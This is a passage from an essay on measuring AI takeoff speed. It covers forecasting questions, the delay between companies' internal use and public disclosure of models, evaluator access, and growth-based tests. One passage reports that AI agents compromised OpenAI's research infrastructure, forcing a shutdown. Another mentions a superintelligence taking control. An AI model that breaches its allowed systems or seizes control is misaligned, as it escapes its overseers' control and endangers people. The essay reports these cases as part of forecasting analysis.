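The Manifold market *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* starts the clock when customers get access to a system whose "AGI Score" is "eventually judged to be above 95%". The score combines ten equally weighted categories of cognitive ability, and GPT-5 got 58%. The clock would start on the release date even if judging took two years. But this leaves out any time the system spent inside the company before release, and a system that never reached customers would not start the clock.

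The Metaculus medians imply that superintelligence will arrive in January 2030, but that date is too late if the first human-level system is kept secret. It comes from adding a gap measured from the system's creation to the date of its public announcement. If the announcement comes 56 days after creation, the implied date moves 56 days earlier, to November 2029. A ten-month delay would move it to March 2029.

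### Models the public had not seen

On September 8, five days after the Astra launch, OpenAI disclosed the stronger internal model behind its Navier–Stokes proof, which shows that the equations can develop a singularity in finite time. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem, at a cost in the millions of dollars. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes a timeline from OpenAI in which the effort began on September 1 and the agents had their proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agent started.

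OpenAI was therefore already using a stronger model when Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". If the threshold for AGI lies between Astra and that model, the clock started before the launch without the public knowing. The start date is still unclear, but OpenAI says a "step change" in the internal model's performance helped inspire the effort, so the model must have existed before September 1.

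A month later, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) revealed another discovery by an unreleased model. The paper gives a faster algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For decades, nobody had found a method much faster than the textbook one, and many results in computer science assumed that none existed. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead found the key algorithm, in a session that used 16 million output tokens and no human input.

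Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two academics in September under a confidentiality agreement. The company gave them access to the public version of Claude, not to the model that had made the discovery. So even experts who know exactly what a hidden model achieved may be unable to test what else it can do.

Both cases show that the best public model is a poor guide to the best model in existence, and that a company may reveal a stronger model only when it has a result to publish. Neither shows that a company was hiding AGI, since a model can excel at mathematics and still fail at other work.

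### How long the delays have been

Data on the delay between internal use and disclosure are patchy. Buck and Anders give figures for GPT-4 and o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gives the date of the model's first internal use.

| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | Public milestone | Delay |
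|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, the main stage of training | Release | About 7 months |
| o1 | Early work known as Q*, by November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Wide internal use, February 24, 2026 | System card, April 7, 2026 | 42 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Training experiments, by July 20, 2026 | Launch, September 3, 2026 | At least 45 days |

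The two delays from 2026 are much shorter than the older ones and close to the 56 days that Metaculus forecasters expect for AGI. However, the delays don't all start and end at the same points. GPT-4 still needed training and testing when its pretraining ended, and Q* was only a forerunner of o1. The Mythos count starts later in development, when an early version was ready for staff to use, and ends with a document instead of a release. Anthropic gave the model to only a few partners, so a clock based on general release would not have started.

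The table also leaves out every model that is still secret. Suppose that half of all models become public after one month and the other half after twelve. Someone who looks at the models created in the past six months will find only one-month delays and may conclude that companies never keep models secret for long. A fair sample would include the internal models behind the Navier–Stokes and 3SUM results, but nobody can calculate their delays without their creation and release dates.

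Buck and Anders estimate that the private information available to an employee of a leading AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. They are unsure of the figure, which covers information about safety methods and how companies make decisions as well as model abilities. They also point out that two months would matter far more during an intelligence explosion, when much more could happen in that time.

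Delays could get longer for several reasons. Safety concerns slowed Astra's release, and stronger models may raise more. Companies may also hold back models they have not finished turning into products. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI launched GPT-5 but planned to wait months before releasing another model that had reached gold-medal standard in mathematics, as Acharya and Delaney note in *The Hidden AI Frontier*. In the version published by AI Frontiers, they argue that a company has every reason to guard a system that speeds up its own research, and that some important systems may never be released.

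### Who could date a hidden start

Outside evaluators are best placed to notice a system while it is still secret. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, got access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the pilot exercise in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment ran from February 16 to March 16, and Anthropic opened Mythos to its staff during that time. An evaluator with access to a company's newest model at such a time could later confirm that the model existed weeks before the public heard of it.

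A visit by evaluators shows only that a system existed by a certain day. Suppose they visit a company every six months and find no AGI in January, AGI in July and superintelligence the following January. The time between AGI and superintelligence could be anything from a few days to almost a year. Evaluators who stayed inside the company could narrow that uncertainty to days, if the company showed them every model and let them publish the dates.

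Companies also control much of what evaluators see. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a system in which companies grant access voluntarily, and evaluators "have to stay on their good side" and often get little time for testing. Evaluators may learn things they cannot publish. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its February 2026 risk report and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

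Disclosure laws could produce a more regular record. Buck and Anders mention California's SB 53, which requires companies to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months on risks from models they use internally. Those reports could help investigators date a system to within a few months, but because they concern risk, a company might say little about a very capable model that it considered safe. The federal framework that 潘 describes requires companies to file with the government before they release a model to the public, so a company would not have to file if it kept its best system for its own research.

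A security incident can lead a company to reveal when a system existed, even if it had not planned to publish that information. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On September 6, it published a description of the effects, including a chart of computing use that showed Astra-class experiments in July. The chart gave outsiders some evidence of when Astra existed. They would not get this kind of evidence about a secret system that caused no incident.

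OpenAI wants companies to be required to track publicly how far AI is automating AI research. In its own research organization, the total running time of agents was below the total hours of human work before June 2026, and by mid-August it was 3.1 times as high. Historians could use a continuous series like this to date a milestone that nobody had defined at the time. But running time is a poor measure of the quality of the work. OpenAI also warns that the measures that are easiest to collect are often hard to interpret.

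Decades later, investigators may have better evidence, such as company records, staff testimony and the models themselves. If a developer had saved a copy of each model, researchers could give the old copies a test developed later and find the first one that passed. To show that nobody had altered the files, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of each model when its training ended. This is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file, and publishing it would not reveal what the model could do.

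Retesting also has a problem, because a model's score can depend heavily on the software around it, as Astra's did on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. A saved model from 2026 might pass a test for AGI with software from 2040 but fail with the software its developer had at the time. Historians would have to decide whether AGI arrived when the developer trained the model or when someone first worked out how to use it.

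## Questions that replace AGI with another starting point

Some forecasters have tried to measure takeoff without deciding when AGI arrives. They look at economic growth, ask about a fixed date, or start the clock at a narrower milestone inside an AI company.

### Economic growth with no starting event

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Christiano expects a slow takeoff. He argues that before AI can make the economy grow by 100% a year, weaker AI should make it grow by perhaps 50% a year, probably years earlier.

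Output doubles in four years if it grows by about 19% a year. At 3% a year, a more usual rate, doubling takes about 23 years. In these two invented examples, the first one-year doubling comes in year 5:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total growth in years 1 to 4 | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First economy | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% | 157% | Slow |
| Second economy | 3% | 3% | 3% | 10% | 100% | 20% | Fast |

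*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that gradual progress in AI could still fail Christiano's test for slow takeoff. If AI starts as a tiny part of the economy, its growth hardly shows in total output until it is about to take over. A commenter on the essay replied by calculating what happens if AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI grows from almost nothing to matching human output, which nearly doubles the economy. Ordinary growth in human output completes that four-year doubling, so takeoff counts as slow.

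Faster AI growth changes the result. If AI output grew tenfold every year and human output grew by 3%, the economy's first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced about an eighth as much as people. The economy would have grown by 26% in the previous four years, so takeoff would count as fast.

People can apply the test without recognising AGI, and nobody can argue that the first doubling has already happened. But a secret AI system would barely affect output until its owner put it to work, so the test could miss the most important part of takeoff. Critics also point out that a superintelligence could take control, or kill everyone, while the economy was still growing at 5% a year. Neither doubling would then occur, so the test would have no result.

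Output can also lag behind AI's abilities because companies need time to reorganise around a new technology, and measured output may even fall at first. Price indexes can also hide AI's progress. If AI makes half of all goods ten thousand times cheaper instead of ten times cheaper, measured output may hardly differ, because the other half dominates the total. Statisticians publish world figures months after a year ends and then revise them, so the test is more useful for studying the past than for giving warning.

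### A fixed date

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In 2025 its panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The scenarios describe what AI can do reliably and affordably, even if few people use it.

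*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a critical forum post, reproduces the survey question, which asked what percent of LEAP panelists will choose each of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios at the end of 2030 "as best matching the general level of AI progress". The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow.

The institute first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. The forum post objected that panelists had predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities. One panelist might be 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and another 99% sure, but both would write 30%. Similarly, if forecasters expect a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning the election may be much higher than 55%.

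One of the LEAP report's authors replied in a personal capacity. Having the panel judge the outcome lets the Forecasting Research Institute reward accurate answers to a question that no single fact can settle. The author agreed to add the words "best matching" but still defended presenting the results as probabilities. After more criticism from a forum user called titotal, the institute went further, and by December 2, 2025, it had reworded both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

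An example shows why the correction matters. Kira thinks there is a 30% chance of progress so fast that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid". Otherwise, she expects 10% to choose it. Her expected share is

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%.

Leo is certain that AI in 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that 34% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate". He and Kira both answer 34%, but he sees no chance that "rapid" will win the vote, while she sees a 30% chance. A scenario's expected share of the vote equals its probability of winning only if the panel is sure to be unanimous.

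The post also objected that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress, which might push people's answers up. The LEAP author replied that panelists who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some thought AI had already reached that level. Using a fixed date therefore doesn't settle disagreements about what current AI can do.

Even with perfect probabilities, the question would measure how far AI gets by 2030 rather than how quickly it advances after a milestone. Suppose Maya expects AGI at the end of 2027 and the rapid scenario three years later, while Nils expects AGI in June 2030 and the rapid scenario by December. Both would predict votes for "rapid", though the gap Maya expects between AGI and the rapid scenario is six times as long. Olga agrees with Nils that the gap will be six months but expects AGI in 2035, so she would predict votes for "slow".

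A fixed date arrives whether or not AGI does, so a forecast tied to one can eventually be checked. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in 2026. One early success doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but several would suggest that the panel tends to underestimate the pace of progress.

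### Starting from an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts its takeoff estimates before AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define an automated coder as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone comes early enough for the clock to cover the period when AI speeds up AI research. In August 2026 the three forecasters gave these dates, assuming that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible:

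| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo have changed their estimates of the time from an automated coder to superintelligence several times. In an earlier round, Lifland's median was two years and Kokotajlo's was one and a half. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) instead compared actual progress with their scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. It found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about 18 months.

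The AI Futures Project says it changed its model in August to allow for the time needed to train new systems, which made takeoff somewhat slower. Kokotajlo and Lifland then both assumed a faster takeoff than the model gave, Lifland mainly because AI could also speed up hardware design and production. Halstead capped the time between an automated coder and AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of his simulations. In a quarter of them, he set a minimum of six months, in case some research steps can't be hurried.

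The latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026), focuses on a later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

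If no company had an automated coder by November 10, expert-beating AI can arrive before 2028 only if it comes less than 14 months after the first automated coder. The forecasters' dates therefore imply at least a 35% to 65% chance of a takeoff that fast. The chance is higher if they also think a later start could lead to an equally fast takeoff. However, expert-beating AI is less capable than superintelligence, which the group defines as AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

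An outsider would struggle to confirm that a company has an automated coder. No company will ever have to choose between all its engineers and all its coding AI, so somebody has to infer what it would choose. One clue is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026 and thought that an automated coder would correspond to about 20. He expected the part above 1 to double every five months. The wait is then

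5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. But he treats 1.04 as a rough lower bound for the uplift in August, and starting from there, the same formula gives a wait of about 44 months, until spring 2030.

Measurements of uplift vary widely. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4x. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x in an experiment, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. METR (2026) also found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

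Task length is another possible clue, but METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing one uncertain assumption about how task length grows could move the AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This is one reason the group now gives more weight to uplift. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts with internal company data and finds that extrapolations from benchmarks put the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's.

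Inspectors with access to a company can do better, though they may be unable to publish their evidence. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues named this assessment as the main reason for their shorter timelines, so their new dates depend heavily on evidence that most readers can't check.

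Inspectors and companies can also disagree about whether a milestone has been reached. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Inspectors and companies could have the same dispute about an automated coder months after it arrives. Such disputes may become harder to settle, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

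### A more exact definition of AGI

LEAP's spring 2026 survey kept AGI but defined it more carefully. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, an AGI system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. AGI arrives when more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that such a system exists.

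This definition fixes several faults in older ones. It covers both occupations and tasks, which the AI Impacts surveys put in separate questions with very different results. It leaves out physical work. It also compares AI with professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard won't rise as people get better tools. A footnote in the survey's summary describes the milestone less carefully, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

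Requiring a commercial product makes the start visible, but the clock won't start while a company keeps its system private. The vote may also come long after the system goes on sale, and panelists could still disagree about whether it passes in every occupation.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. A single person with these beliefs would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and a 50% chance by about 2058. The AI Futures Project's forecasters put the chance of AI that beats even the top experts before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In their account, much of takeoff would be over before LEAP's starting point.

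The institute's summary of the survey includes forecasts for the date of AGI and mentions a question about when the rapid scenario will arrive, but has no question about the time between AGI and a later milestone. An earlier pilot survey by METR (2025) and the institute came closer to asking this. In it, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, if certain hypothetical developments occurred. With 18 participants, the survey was better suited to finding disagreements than to producing a reliable median.

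### One takeoff question, rewritten

A typical takeoff question reads: "After AGI is created, how many months will it be until the first superintelligence?" Suppose researchers want to rewrite this question and open the new version on January 1, 2027.

A question about the gap first needs to define both events in the same terms. The start can be LEAP's definition. The end could be when an AI outperforms a team of ten leading professionals in each of the same occupations, again on 90% of tasks and within the same cost limit. The date of each event would be the day the system went on sale. Secret development could still distort the gap, but everyone would be forecasting the same two public dates.

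Next, the researchers appoint judges, such as a panel of 100 experts who vote every month on whether each event has happened. The panel could then set the date as the median of its members' answers. Requiring a majority in two consecutive months would prevent most accidental starts. In the earlier example of monthly votes on Manifold, where 45% of users believed that AGI existed, this rule would cut the chance of an accidental start within six months from 58% to about 8%.

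Because the panel might decide that AGI arrived before the question opened, forecasters should give one answer for that case and another for AGI arriving later. In the first case, they estimate the time from January 1, 2027 to superintelligence, because a new opinion about which past system counts as AGI should not change when they expect superintelligence. In the second, they estimate the time from AGI to superintelligence.

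Finally, the researchers assign each forecaster at random to one of two formats, since the format itself may affect the answers. The finished question has these parts:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Past or future | How likely is it that the panel will date AGI before January 1, 2027? |
| If past, fixed intervals | How likely is superintelligence within 1, 5 and 20 years of January 1, 2027? |
| If past, fixed probabilities | How long after January 1, 2027 will the chance of superintelligence reach 10%, 50% and 90%? You may answer "never". |
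| If future, fixed intervals | How likely is superintelligence within 1, 5 and 20 years of AGI? |
| If future, fixed probabilities | How long after AGI will the chance of superintelligence reach 10%, 50% and 90%? You may answer "never". |
| No start | If the panel has not recognised AGI by the end of 2060, the answers for a future start receive no score. |

Suppose the panel votes yes in March and April 2027 and dates AGI to October 2026. The researchers then score the answers forecasters gave for the case where AGI had already arrived, and discard the others. If superintelligence goes on sale in October 2028, it comes 24 months after AGI but only 21 months after the forecasters answered.

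Before the question opens to forecasters, the panel could test the definitions by voting on GPT-6 Astra and a few older models. If its members split evenly over Astra, the researchers could ask which occupations caused the disagreement and rewrite that part of the definition.
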